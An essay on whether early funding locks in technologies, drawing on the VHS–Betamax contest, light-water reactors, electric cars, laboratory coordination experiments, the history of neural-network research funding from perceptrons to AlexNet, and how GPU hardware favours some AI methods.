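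Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that the market was flexible enough to move to the better path. That is fair, but Betamax's lead was relatively easy to overturn. Few households owned a recorder in 1977 and film rental had barely started, so Betamax owners benefited little from other people owning one. Increasing returns may have mattered more later. By the early 1980s Betamax could record for five hours, which Liebowitz and Margolis think might have satisfied most people, but it kept losing ground.

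### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear power is the case that bears most directly on whether wealthy funders decide which technology succeeds, because a patron made the early choices. Most reactors need a moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split more uranium, and all need a coolant to carry the heat away. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Britain and France began with graphite as the moderator and gas as the coolant. Canada used heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. These rival designs could run on natural uranium. Ordinary water absorbs more neutrons than graphite or heavy water does, so light-water reactors need enriched uranium, which the United States was already making for its weapons.

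The US Navy wanted reactors for submarines. Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the programme, strongly favoured pressurised water, a light-water design in which high pressure stops the coolant from boiling. John Lindberg writes in Nuclear Engineering International that the Navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine *Seawolf*. That reactor offered better performance on paper but was less reliable. Rickover's organisation later directed construction of the first large American civilian nuclear plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957 with a pressurised-water reactor.

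Robin Cowan used this history to argue for lock-in in a 1990 article on reactors. Cowan argued that light water was widely considered inferior, but that the Navy's early adoption and heavy spending on development gave it a long head start. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was entrenched. Lindberg agrees, and points to light water's inefficient use of fuel and the waste it leaves. Current practice treats 96% of spent fuel as waste, although other kinds of reactor could use it.

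Light water's rivals also had military patrons, so military money alone cannot explain its success. Operators could refuel gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors without shutting them down, which made these reactors useful for producing plutonium for bombs. Lindberg notes that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled designs seemed likely to dominate. Light water drew ahead after American military interest shifted from plutonium to propulsion.

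In *Innovation Pathway Study*, written for the US Department of Energy, Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues (2016) conclude instead that light water won because it was the most economical and reliable technology in the government's own trials. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran American nuclear research, did try many alternatives. Between 1951 and 1969, it and its partners started up more than twenty experimental reactors, with coolants that included liquid sodium, helium and an organic liquid. From 1955, it also helped electricity companies build demonstration plants.

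| Reactor type | Demonstration plants completed |
|---|---|
| Light water | Dresden (1959), Yankee Rowe (1961), Elk River (1962), Big Rock Point (1963), La Crosse (1967), San Onofre (1967), Haddam Neck (1968), and Pathfinder, which never entered commercial operation |
| Sodium-cooled, graphite-moderated | Hallam (1962) |
| Sodium-cooled, fast (no moderator) | Fermi 1 (1963), which never entered commercial operation |
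| Organic-moderated | Piqua (1963) |
| Heavy water | Carolinas-Virginia Tube Reactor (1963) |
| High-temperature gas-cooled | Peach Bottom (1967) |

The alternatives did badly. Hallam and Piqua had both closed by 1966, and Fermi 1 had continuing safety and technical problems. But the trial was uneven. Light water had eight plants and each rival had one, so it was hard to tell a bad plant from a bad design. Pathfinder, a light-water plant, also failed, but this did no lasting damage to light water because the other seven plants worked. The trial was also short. A New Jersey electricity company placed the first fully private order for a large light-water plant, Oyster Creek, in 1963, when none of the five rival plants had run for as long as two years and Peach Bottom had not yet opened.

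Cowan's argument and the Department of Energy study are therefore compatible. Light water may well have performed best in the trials because the Navy had already paid for years of work on it. An engineer choosing a reactor in 1963 would have been right to pick it, just as the first adopter in Arthur's example is right to pick A. The trials couldn't show how good heavy water or gas cooling would have become with similar spending.

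Canada built a fleet of heavy-water reactors and exported them, so at least one rival to light water could work commercially with a committed backer. France was already running its own gas-graphite reactors when it switched to light water in 1969, largely because it expected cheaper electricity. This suggests that light water was the better purchase by then, but French buyers were comparing their own design with one that already had a large American industry behind it.

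Only some of the American government's support favoured light water. Gillespie and colleagues put the Commission's spending on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972 at $12.7 billion in 2010 prices. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped what a plant's owner would have to pay after an accident, may have been worth even more. The manufacturers General Electric and Westinghouse told Congress that they wouldn't sell commercial reactors without such protection. But the cap applied to every design, so it helps explain why America built reactors, not why it chose light water. The Navy's programme and the Commission's later decisions did favour light water. After failures among the alternatives, the Commission put most of its effort into improving light water, and it opened the last round of its demonstration programme, in 1962, only to proven technologies.

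Private money then enlarged the lead. In 1963 General Electric began to sell complete plants at a fixed price, and Westinghouse followed. The two companies lost a lot of money on about 14 of these contracts before they stopped offering them in 1966. In the next year and a half, electricity companies ordered 44 more plants without a fixed price. The manufacturers were in effect paying early adopters, as Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a technology to do, but their technology was already ahead.

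By the time the first full-sized commercial plants were running, at the end of the 1960s, customers had already ordered another 70 gigawatts of capacity without knowing much about how such plants would perform. Costs then rose. Plants finished after 1975 took on average more than twice as long to build as earlier ones, and those finished after 1985 cost more than three times as much as those finished before then. Gillespie and colleagues list stricter safety rules, larger and more complex designs and inexperienced buyers as likely causes, but can't say how much each contributed. Experience helped operators keep plants running more of the time. So if increasing returns locked in light-water reactors, they must have come mainly from operating skill, established suppliers and regulations written around the design, rather than from cheaper construction.

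It is still unknown whether the country lost anything by this. Electricity companies in the 1960s had no reliable cost figures even for the reactors they were buying, let alone for the alternatives, so the evidence supports at most second-degree path dependence for them. The Commission is easier to criticise, because it could have paid for a second heavy-water or gas-cooled plant, or waited for results from Peach Bottom, before narrowing its programme. That would have cost more and taken longer, and nobody has shown that it would have changed the choice.

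### Cars

In 1900 it wasn't obvious which kind of car would win. American manufacturers built roughly 1,700 steam, 1,600 electric and 900 petrol cars that year. Steam cars were powerful but slow to start, and they needed frequent refills of water. Electric cars were quiet and easy to drive, but they had a short range and most of the countryside had no electricity. Petrol stores far more energy per kilogram than the lead-acid batteries of the time. Ford began to mass-produce a cheap petrol car, the Model T, and from 1912 electric starters removed the need for a hand crank, one of the petrol car's worst drawbacks. Private manufacturers and their customers paid for most of this development, with no dominant patron.

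For most of the next century, only petrol cars benefited from continued improvement, filling stations and trained mechanics. Some writers on path dependence have suggested that electric cars might have been better if they had received the same investment. Liebowitz and Margolis consider this kind of claim untestable.

The return of electric cars provides part of an answer. The International Energy Agency counted more than 17 million electric cars sold in 2024, including plug-in hybrids. They made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide, almost half of those sold in China and about a tenth of those sold in the United States. The agency forecast that the worldwide share would exceed a quarter in 2025.

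Lindberg cites a 1996 paper on electric vehicles in which Cowan and Staffan Hultén named three ways out of lock-in: a crisis in the existing technology, regulation, and niche markets where a newcomer can develop. All three helped electric cars. City smog and later climate change counted against petrol. California ordered carmakers in 1990 to start selling zero-emission vehicles, the European Union set limits on carbon dioxide, and China subsidised both buyers and manufacturers. The niche was portable electronics such as video cameras, for which Sony first sold lithium-ion batteries in 1991. Demand from cameras, phones and laptops paid for years of improvement before the batteries were cheap enough for cars.

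Electric cars also avoided much of the usual coordination problem, because most homes in rich countries already had electricity and many owners could charge overnight. Hydrogen cars, which need a new network of filling stations, have sold in tiny numbers.

The lock-in to petrol was real, since only outside shocks ended it, but it wasn't permanent. It is much harder to say that petrol was the wrong choice in 1910. Chemists worked out the materials for lithium-ion batteries mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, so no carmaker in 1910 could have bought one or known how to develop it. More electric cars on the road would have strengthened the incentive to improve batteries, but that might only have led to better lead-acid ones.

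### Markets in the laboratory

Historical cases leave open which technology was better, but in a laboratory experiment the experimenter decides this by setting the payoffs. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had groups of people choose repeatedly between two competing platforms, one worse than the other. The worse platform started with a monopoly in some runs, but the subjects never got stuck on it in any of the sixty runs. The economists concluded that the QWERTY problem is more a concern among theorists than a problem in real markets.

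In *Platform Selection in the Lab* (2014), Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with 108 students in Norway. Each market had four people, two of each type, like buyers and sellers. Each person earned more when people of the other type chose the same platform, and usually less when the other person of their own type did. For the first five of 15 rounds, everyone had to use the same platform. After that, they chose freely and simultaneously, without talking to one another.

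In one version, each player earns 9 a round after fees if all four use the better platform, and 7 if all four use the worse one. A player who switches from the worse platform alone earns only 1, so several players have to switch at about the same time. With Hossain and Morgan's original payoffs, players did so, and the better platform's share of choices rose above 80% within a few free-choice rounds and stayed there.

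Heggedal and Helland then changed a single payoff. When three players were on the worse platform and one had left, the player who remained there without a competitor of the same type earned 19 instead of 8. That arrangement isn't stable, because the player who left would gain by coming back, so in standard theory the change should make no difference. But the better platform's share stayed below 30% in the last ten rounds. Players also failed to coordinate after a similar change to a second set of payoffs. An earlier version of the work, *Ongoing quest for QWERTY* (2012), had already reported that Hossain and Morgan's result disappeared in this way.

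Heggedal and Helland favour simple learning from rewards as the explanation. Players who once earned a lot on a platform tend to return to it, even when the conditions that made it profitable have gone. Heggedal and Helland also found that an initial monopoly for the worse platform significantly reduced later coordination on the better one, contrary to the earlier experiments.

In a follow-up, *Competing Matchmakers*, Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) found that markets moved to the more efficient platform when the two differed mainly in quality. But Heggedal and Helland note that in the same study, the better platform's share stayed around 50 to 60% when it was also the riskier choice if others failed to follow. Together, the experiments show that people can often coordinate their way out of a bad start, but whether they do depends on details of the payoffs that an outside observer might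 think irrelevant.

The experiments also leave out much of what happened in the historical cases. In a blog post, Bozzo (2009) objected that Hossain and Morgan's payoffs are inconsistent with learning by doing, in which a technology improves as people use it. Players in these games can switch after every round and have no skills to relearn, and the platform they rejected stays as good as it was at the start. A rejected reactor design falls further behind with every year of work on its competitor. The experiments are therefore useful evidence about how people agree on a standard, but much weaker evidence about how they choose what to develop.

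### What the cases support together

In none of the four histories was the losing technology clearly better at the time in a way that people could have known. This is evidence against the view that such mistakes are common, because advocates of path dependence picked these examples as promising ones. The evidence is limited, though, because a technology that lost its funding early enough would never have been built and tested, and so would not have become a famous example.

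The cases differ most in how the challenging technology could be improved and tested. VHS needed one feature that a shopper could check in a store. Electric cars needed a battery that other industries were willing to pay for. A new reactor type needs a full-sized plant and years of operation before anyone knows what its electricity costs, and few other industries have a reason to develop its parts. An early lead should therefore last longest where a fair test of a rival is expensive and other industries have little reason to develop its parts. By this reasoning, an approach to AI that researchers can test on a small budget has a better chance than one whose strengths appear only at the scale of a frontier lab.

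Light-water reactors are the clearest case of money changing the course of a technology. The Navy funded them to power submarines, and that choice would have been sensible even if they had turned out to be a poor way to supply cities with electricity. A wealthy funder can therefore influence which technology later succeeds in another market without having a view on which one should succeed there.

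## How neural networks lost their backers and won them back

The US Navy, whose submarine programme greatly helped light-water reactors, also paid for the best-known early neural network. But a richer military funder preferred the rival approach to AI, and by about 1970 most American researchers had given up on neural networks. They returned in the 1980s, faded again and have dominated since about 2012. The funder's preference helped keep neural networks out of favour for years, but the delay also had other causes.

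### ARPA and the symbolic laboratories

Symbolic AI began with modest funding. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched the field, and the Air Force and Navy supported small groups afterwards. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how funding grew after 1962, when the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA) opened a computing office.

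ARPA concentrated its AI money on the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon University. About a third of the $2.3 million a year for MIT's Project MAC, roughly $770,000, went to AI, with few specific objectives. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) cites an estimate that ARPA supplied about 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964.

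The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that ARPA supported well-connected groups without holding formal competitive reviews or asking for specific results. J.C.R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, had been on MIT's faculty. He gave MIT a great deal of money, went back there to run Project MAC, and later returned to ARPA for a second term. Haigh calls this a little too cosy by modern standards, but notes that the same office and methods helped produce computer graphics, time-sharing and the internet. Informal grants can work very well when the funder has good judgement, but ARPA's also meant that nobody there had to compare a proposal for symbolic AI with one for neural networks.

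The grants paid for computers as well as salaries, and few other groups could afford adequate computers. A neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract laboratory separate from the university's AI laboratory, had no computer for simulations until 1964, late in its project. The favoured laboratories had the machines to produce the results and train the students that justified the next grant, a small example of increasing returns.

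### The Navy and the perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, called his neural networks perceptrons. The Office of Naval Research paid for the first large one, the Mark 1, which his team built at the end of the 1950s. It had 400 light sensors, 512 intermediate units and eight output units. The wiring from the sensors to the intermediate units was fixed and mostly random. Only the strengths of the connections to the output units changed during training, and a small motor adjusted each one.

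After each example, the learning rule changed the strength of each adjustable connection by η(t − o)v, where t is the output the trainer wanted (0 or 1), o is the output the machine gave, v is the signal that came in through the connection and η is a small step size. If the machine's answer was correct, the strengths stayed the same. Rosenblatt showed that if any setting of these connections solved a task, the rule would find one in a finite number of steps, but his result didn't establish which tasks had a solution.

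At a Navy press event in July 1958, Rosenblatt demonstrated a perceptron simulated on an IBM computer. It learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right, and got 97 out of 100 right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The perceptron, however, grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on its sensors, not by shape, so it could not recognise a square that had moved. Rosenblatt admitted this in his papers.

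It is uncertain how much money Rosenblatt received. Marvin Denicoff, who managed grants at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that the office had about $40,000 or $50,000 to offer in the 1960s, while ARPA could give hundreds of thousands or millions. Richard O'Brien, a colleague at Cornell University, recalled after Rosenblatt's death in 1971 that Rosenblatt had once received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Denicoff and O'Brien could both be right if O'Brien was including grants from several agencies and money for Rosenblatt's other research, such as his experiments on memory in rats.

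Denicoff said Rosenblatt failed to attract larger sums because he wasn't offering a big practical return. Politics may also have hurt him. He had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War and never received a security clearance, but the Navy funded him anyway.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky, who had co-founded MIT's AI project, and the mathematician Seymour Papert began studying the perceptron's limits in about 1963 and published their study in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. Both later said that money was part of their motive. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers had been trying to get funds for bigger machines although they didn't seem to be getting anywhere. The most influential critics of neural networks therefore belonged to a group that competed with neural network researchers for funding. That is a reason to read the critics' opinions with care,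 though it doesn't affect whether their theorems are correct.

The usual illustration is exclusive-or, a task in which a unit must fire when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least θ, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs (0 or 1), w₁ and w₂ are the connection strengths and θ is the threshold. The unit must not fire when both inputs are off, so θ is greater than 0. It must fire when either input is on alone, so w₁ and w₂ are each at least θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on, whatever strengths and threshold are chosen.

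Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This unit fires only when both inputs are on, and it then subtracts 2 from the total. With w₁, w₂ and θ all equal to 1, the total is 1 for either input alone and 0 for both together, as the task requires.

According to a popular story, researchers abandoned neural networks when the book *Perceptrons* revealed that they couldn't compute exclusive-or. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, calls this a myth, because McCulloch and Pitts had shown in 1943 that neural networks could compute any logical function. A 1961 review of the field had already used exclusive-or to explain why one trainable layer wasn't enough.

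The book's main theorems covered machines like Rosenblatt's, with fixed intermediate units that are each connected to part of the picture and one layer of adjustable connections. Such a machine can tell whether the number of lit points is odd only if at least one intermediate unit is connected to every point. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, it needs a unit connected to a number of points that grows without limit as the picture gets larger. These results hold for any learning rule, so they were a good reason not to pay for a bigger Mark 1.

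Minsky and Papert had no comparable proof for networks with several trainable layers, only an intuitive judgement that this extension would be sterile. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in a 1970 review that no enthusiast would consider their single-layer machine a typical perceptron. Papert conceded in 1988 that AI researchers had treated their book as proof that neural networks were bad in general.

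### Institutional power or a missing method

Olazaran argues that the usual account, in which *Perceptrons* refuted neural networks and the field sensibly moved on, was accepted because symbolic AI had the institutional support, including ARPA's money, the leading laboratories, the computers and the students. The belief that no credible alternative existed also helped to justify that support. *Computers and Thought*, the main early collection of AI papers, left out neural networks in 1963 because its editors thought progress on them was "barely discernible". In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who led the work at Carnegie Mellon, cited the absence of competing hypotheses as evidence for the symbolic approach. Their argument was partly circular, since few people had been able to work on a competitor.

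Olazaran shows convincingly that what the book proved differed from what people took from it. But his interviews give less support to the idea that power caused the collapse, because they describe a technical obstacle that neural network researchers knew well. In 1962 Rosenblatt published a list of fifteen unsolved problems. One was how to train the connections before the last layer. Another was how to separate a figure from its background, on which he had made almost no progress.

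Networks with several layers were hard to train because the learning rule needs t, the correct output, for each unit. The trainer can supply t for an output unit, but nobody knows what an intermediate unit should have done. Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who had developed a similar rule with his student Marcian Hoff, told Olazaran that his group "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training several layers. Charles Rosen's group at SRI also failed.

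Widrow turned to adaptive filters, which use the same kind of learning to clean up signals. His rule worked extremely well for this, and engineers later built it into modems and echo cancellers for telephone lines. Rosen's group ran short of money around 1966, found each improvement harder to make than the last, and moved to robotics within symbolic AI, which ARPA was willing to fund.

Two of the three main American groups had therefore stopped about three years before *Perceptrons* appeared. Michael Arbib, a neural network researcher whom Liu quotes, also thinks funding and fashion had shifted before the book came out. Minsky had more influence than the publication date suggests, since he had argued with Rosenblatt at conferences from the late 1950s. Nils Nilsson recalled a researcher at SRI warning him in 1961 that working on neural networks could damage his reputation. Even so, Widrow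 left because his method worked for one use but not the other.

The missing method better explains why these groups stopped, while the strength of symbolic AI better explains why so few people in the United States took up the problem again in the 1970s. By then, a student who wanted to try would have had no large laboratory, established group of colleagues or obvious funder.

### Was there a winter in the 1970s?

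An "AI winter" is a period in which funders lose faith in AI as a whole. Popular histories usually date the first to 1974–1980 and attribute it to a British report and an American law. If these histories are right, neural networks may have lost funding simply because all of AI did.

Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, wrote the report in 1973 for Britain's Science Research Council. According to Haigh, the council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the country's most important centre for AI. Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he opposed spending on a general science of machine intelligence that would unite the two. He was not attacking neural networks, which could still be studied as part of brain research, and Olazaran notes that such work stayed relatively strong in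 Europe.

In the United States, Congress restricted military support for basic research during the Vietnam War. The National Research Council dates the change to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which required research to have a direct and apparent military use. Haigh dates the explicit limit on ARPA to 1973. The Department of Defense also heard about Lighthill's doubts. It set up its own panel on AI, then moved money from robotics to practical military projects. That hurt SRI, where researchers who had once worked on neural networks now depended on robotics.

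Haigh doubts that there was a general collapse. The AI special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the computer scientists' professional society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and about 3,500 by mid-1978. The society as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Membership reflects interest rather than money, so these figures alone can't rule out a funding crisis. But the National Research Council found that ARPA's AI funding for its three favoured universities hardly fell, though the agency demanded more reports and more tangible results.

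Symbolic AI kept growing, so a shortage of money across AI doesn't explain why neural networks nearly disappeared from American AI. O'Brien blamed the Mansfield Amendment for Rosenblatt's loss of funds. That cut was unrelated to the merits of perceptrons, but it provides little evidence about the effect of money, because Widrow's and Rosen's groups had already left the field and Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident two years after the amendment.

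An unfashionable method survived inside an ARPA programme on speech recognition. From 1971 the agency spent $3 million a year on the programme, and most of the researchers tried to give their software knowledge of grammar and of what a speaker might mean. At Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker relied instead on the probabilities of sounds and word sequences, and their system soon did better than its competitors. They moved to IBM in 1975, and IBM kept investing after ARPA ended the programme. Products based on statistical methods eventually dominated the market. Unlike Rosenblatt, the Bakers benefited from a common task on which people could compare results and from a second patron when the first withdrew.

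### The return in the 1980s

The method that Rosenblatt and Widrow had lacked is called back-propagation. It gives each intermediate unit a share of the blame for the errors of the units it feeds. For an intermediate unit j, the error is

δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) × Σₖ wⱼₖδₖ

Here δₖ is the error of a later unit k, wⱼₖ is the strength of the connection from j to k, aⱼ is the total input to j, and f′ is the slope of the curve that turns a unit's input into its output. The sum runs over all the units that j feeds. The connection from an earlier unit i to j then changes by ηδⱼvᵢ, where vᵢ is the signal from i. This is Rosenblatt's rule with a calculated error instead of one the trainer could see. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time.

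The slope explains much of the earlier failure. Units in the 1960s switched abruptly from 0 to 1, so their slope was zero everywhere except at the jump, and every correction would have been zero. Researchers first had to replace the switch with a smooth curve. Widrow later said nobody in his field knew this at the time.

The idea then spread slowly, mainly for reasons other than money. Paul Werbos worked out back-propagation in 1971 or 1972 as a doctoral student at Harvard. His committee wanted theorems, and Minsky declined to help because biologists held that neurons produce only ones and zeros. Werbos lost his funding for a time and went hungry. The method was in his thesis, but he didn't publish it more widely until 1982. Geoffrey Hinton, who later helped make it famous, resisted trying it for several years because he expected it to get stuck on poor solutions and preferred a more elegant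 method of his own. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams published results showing that networks trained with back-propagation developed useful intermediate units, and other researchers quickly took it up.

Olazaran cites a survey of publications which estimated that the number of neural network researchers rose from about 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. About 1,500 people attended the first big conference in 1987. DARPA began a study of the field that October. The study proposed spending $390 million over eight years, and the agency approved $33 million over 28 months, starting in 1989. That is about $14 million a year, or roughly 5% of what the federal government spent on AI in 1988. The researchers arrived before DARPA's money, so it cannot have caused the revival. The programme aimed partly to compare neural networks with symbolic AI and other methods on the same problems,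 a test that nobody had paid for in the 1960s.

Symbolic AI soon lost favour too. In 1983 DARPA had announced a ten-year, $1 billion programme, and companies had invested heavily in expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. Many of these systems failed when circumstances changed slightly, and cheaper workstations destroyed the market for the specialised computers that ran them. What Haigh regards as the real AI winter began in the late 1980s. The large lead that symbolic AI had gained from two decades of concentrated support did not last.

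### A second loss of favour, and 2012

Neural networks went out of fashion again in the 1990s. They were slow to train, and networks with many layers often learned badly. Support vector machines, a statistical method with a single best solution that a computer can reliably find, were easier to analyse and did about as well on many of the small datasets then available. That performance gave researchers a better reason to switch than the earlier intuitive judgement about what neural networks might never do.

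In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme on neural networks under Hinton, by then at the University of Toronto. Its members included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Accounts of its budget range from about $10 million over ten years to $10 million every year. The lower figure seems more plausible for a programme that mainly brought together researchers who already had university posts. If it is right, CIFAR spent about $1 million a year, which is not much more than the AI part of Project MAC received in the 1960s before adjusting for inflation, and far less after.

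CIFAR's funding mostly helped researchers keep working on neural networks. In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues found a way to train deep networks one layer at a time, which revived interest in them. Most later systems did not use that technique, including the one that convinced skeptics that neural networks worked. But the people who had stayed in the field trained the students who built that system.

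Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues created the decisive test, though they had not set out to promote neural networks. They had paid online workers to label millions of photographs for a collection called ImageNet. From 2010, programs in an annual contest had to sort such photographs into 1,000 categories, using about 1.2 million labelled examples. The winners in 2010 and 2011 relied on visual features that people had designed. In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, which they had trained in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Its five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

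Competitors could see the difference at once and copy the method cheaply. Large technology companies began hiring neural network researchers, and within months Google bought the small company Hinton and his two students had founded. As in the 1980s, the large sums came after a successful result. The smaller sums that came earlier more plausibly affected the outcome, because without them there might have been no one in Toronto to enter the contest.

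### Would more money have brought neural networks forward?

Minsky told Olazaran that the story that DARPA killed neural networks was "just a myth". He said the real problem was a lack of good ideas, and that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow for back-propagation anyway.

In 1989 LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a network with 64,660 connections to read handwritten digits from US mail. Training went through 7,291 images 23 times, or 167,693 presentations. Each presentation takes about six arithmetic operations per connection, two to compute the answer and four to calculate the corrections, so the total is about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ operations. The fastest computer of 1969, Control Data's 7600, cost about $5 million, or $1 million a year over five years of continuous use. It could perform perhaps 10 million operations a second on carefully written code.

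The table compares the digit reader with two later successes. The figure for TD-Gammon, a network that learned backgammon in the early 1990s, comes from the discussion under Liu's essay *The perceptron controversy*.

| Network | Operations to train | Time on one 1969 supercomputer | Share of the machine's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit reader, 1989 | 6.5 × 10¹⁰ | about 2 hours | about $200 |
| TD-Gammon, early 1990s | 2 × 10¹³ | about 23 days | about $63,000 |
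| AlexNet, 2012 | about 5 × 10¹⁷ | about 1,600 years | about $1.6 billion |

These figures could be off by a factor of several. They leave out operators, electricity and programming, and they assume an unusually efficient program. A research group would also have needed dozens or hundreds of trial runs before one succeeded. Each run would have taken about a week on the smaller computers that AI laboratories owned, which were perhaps a hundred times slower. Even so, an ARPA laboratory could have afforded to train a digit reader in 1969, and a Navy grant might have covered it, if someone had known how. Minsky was too pessimistic about what the computers could do with small networks.

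No plausible patron, however, could have brought AlexNet's 2012 result forward to the 1970s. The network's 60 million adjustable numbers would not have fitted into the memory of the 1969 machine, and nobody could have collected a million labelled digital photographs then. The result depended on decades of improvement in chips, much of which other industries paid for, and on graphics cards happening to suit neural networks.

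It is debatable whether a 1970s digit reader would have changed much. Liu thinks researchers could have done little with back-propagation in that decade even if they had had it. In the same discussion of Liu's essay, a computer engineer argues that the small programs Minsky favoured made better use of scarce and expensive hardware, because a network has to use every connection for each answer. The engineer adds that simpler methods could already read printed characters. But a network that read handwriting would have given funders measurable results, and measurable results drew people into the field after 1986 and again after 2012.

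More money in the 1960s would have helped only if it had gone to the right problem. Marshall Yovits, who managed Rosenblatt's Navy grants, doubted that a larger perceptron would have been worth building. Rosenblatt's last big machine, Tobermory, filled a room and had about 12,000 adjustable connections, but by the time it was finished in 1967, an ordinary computer could simulate such a network faster. Extra funds might well have gone into more hardware of this kind. Paying more groups to repeat earlier attempts at training several layers would not have helped much either. The three groups that tried all used units with abrupt thresholds, so they were likely to fail for the same reason.

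The strongest argument that funding mattered comes from the 1970s. Werbos had worked out backpropagation by 1972, and supporting him would have cost little more than a student's stipend. If even a few American laboratories had still been working on neural networks, someone there would have had reason to read his thesis. The revival might then have come up to ten years earlier, although Hinton's long reluctance to use the method suggests that interested researchers would not have guaranteed it.

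In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, funders' decision to stop in the mid-1960s was at most second-degree path dependence. They had paid for three serious attempts, all of which had failed on a problem that Rosenblatt himself had named, and nobody knew how to solve it. The neglect of the 1970s comes closer to a remediable mistake. A grant of $50,000 a year was about 6% of what MIT's AI group had received from Project MAC, and even a funder who doubted perceptrons could see that Minsky and Papert had left open the question of perceptrons with several layers. But a reasonable official could also have pointed to many other open questions with equally few results.

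Neural networks were shut out only temporarily. Researchers such as Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan kept working on them through the 1970s, often to study the brain, with support that didn't depend on ARPA's AI programme. Reviving them was also cheap. Reviving a rival to the light-water reactor requires a new plant, but a neural network researcher in 1986 could use the same general-purpose computers as everyone else. ARPA had spent heavily to develop computing for other purposes, and some of that investment ended up helping neural networks, which it had passed over.

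## How chips and software favour some ideas

Today's large AI models run almost entirely on accelerators, chips that do a few kinds of calculation extremely fast and other kinds much more slowly. The main ones are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An idea that needs a different kind of calculation will look slow and expensive on these chips, however good it is.

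### Arithmetic and data movement

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can do arithmetic on them, and fetching is often the slower step. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion matrix operations a second but move only 3.35 trillion bytes, according to *How to Scale Your Model* (Austin, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Google DeepMind. It therefore has to do about 295 operations on each byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy.

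If the H100 multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, with two bytes per number, and handles the whole second matrix at once, it can use each number it fetches thousands of times. If each column of the second matrix instead depends on the result for the column before, the chip does the same amount of arithmetic but has to work through the columns one by one and fetch the first matrix again each time.

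| | Operations | Data moved | Operations per byte | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All columns at once | 137 billion | 0.1 GB | 1,365 | 0.14 milliseconds |
| One column at a time | 137 billion | 137 GB | 1 | 41 milliseconds |

The second method takes almost 300 times as long. A real chip could narrow the gap by keeping part of the matrix in a small, faster memory, but the difference would still be large.

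Sparse calculations, in which most of the numbers are zero, are at a further disadvantage because the H100's fastest circuits work only on full blocks of numbers. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III* gives the chip's peak for ordinary arithmetic as 67 trillion operations a second, about a fifteenth of its matrix rate. If nine out of ten connections in a network are zero, scattered at random, skipping them cuts the arithmetic tenfold. But the chip does the remaining arithmetic fifteen times more slowly, so the sparse network takes about one and a half times as long as the full one. It therefore costs more to run, even though a count of operations would make it look ten times better.

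### Hooker's argument

Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" in *The Hardware Lottery*. An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is neural networks. Ordinary processors can handle many kinds of instructions but run few at the same time, so they are poorly suited to matrix multiplication, which neural networks rely on. Several groups built special computers for AI in the 1980s and 1990s, but many were designed for the logic programs of symbolic AI, and none had enough customers to pay for improved versions. GPUs had enough customers because people bought them to play video games. In the 2000s researchers found that the same chips could train neural networks. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised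 cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

In the cat example, GPUs made a large network much cheaper to train, but Google had already trained one without them. The price still mattered because it determined who could take part. Hinton's students in Toronto could afford the two gaming cards they used to train the 2012 ImageNet winner, but not a cluster like Google's. Customers in another industry had paid for the cards' development, as with the batteries later used in electric cars.

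Hooker calls this a fluke. Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind give Nvidia more credit. Writing on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, they note that the company deliberately made its graphics chips programmable enough for scientific computing before anyone knew neural networks would need them.

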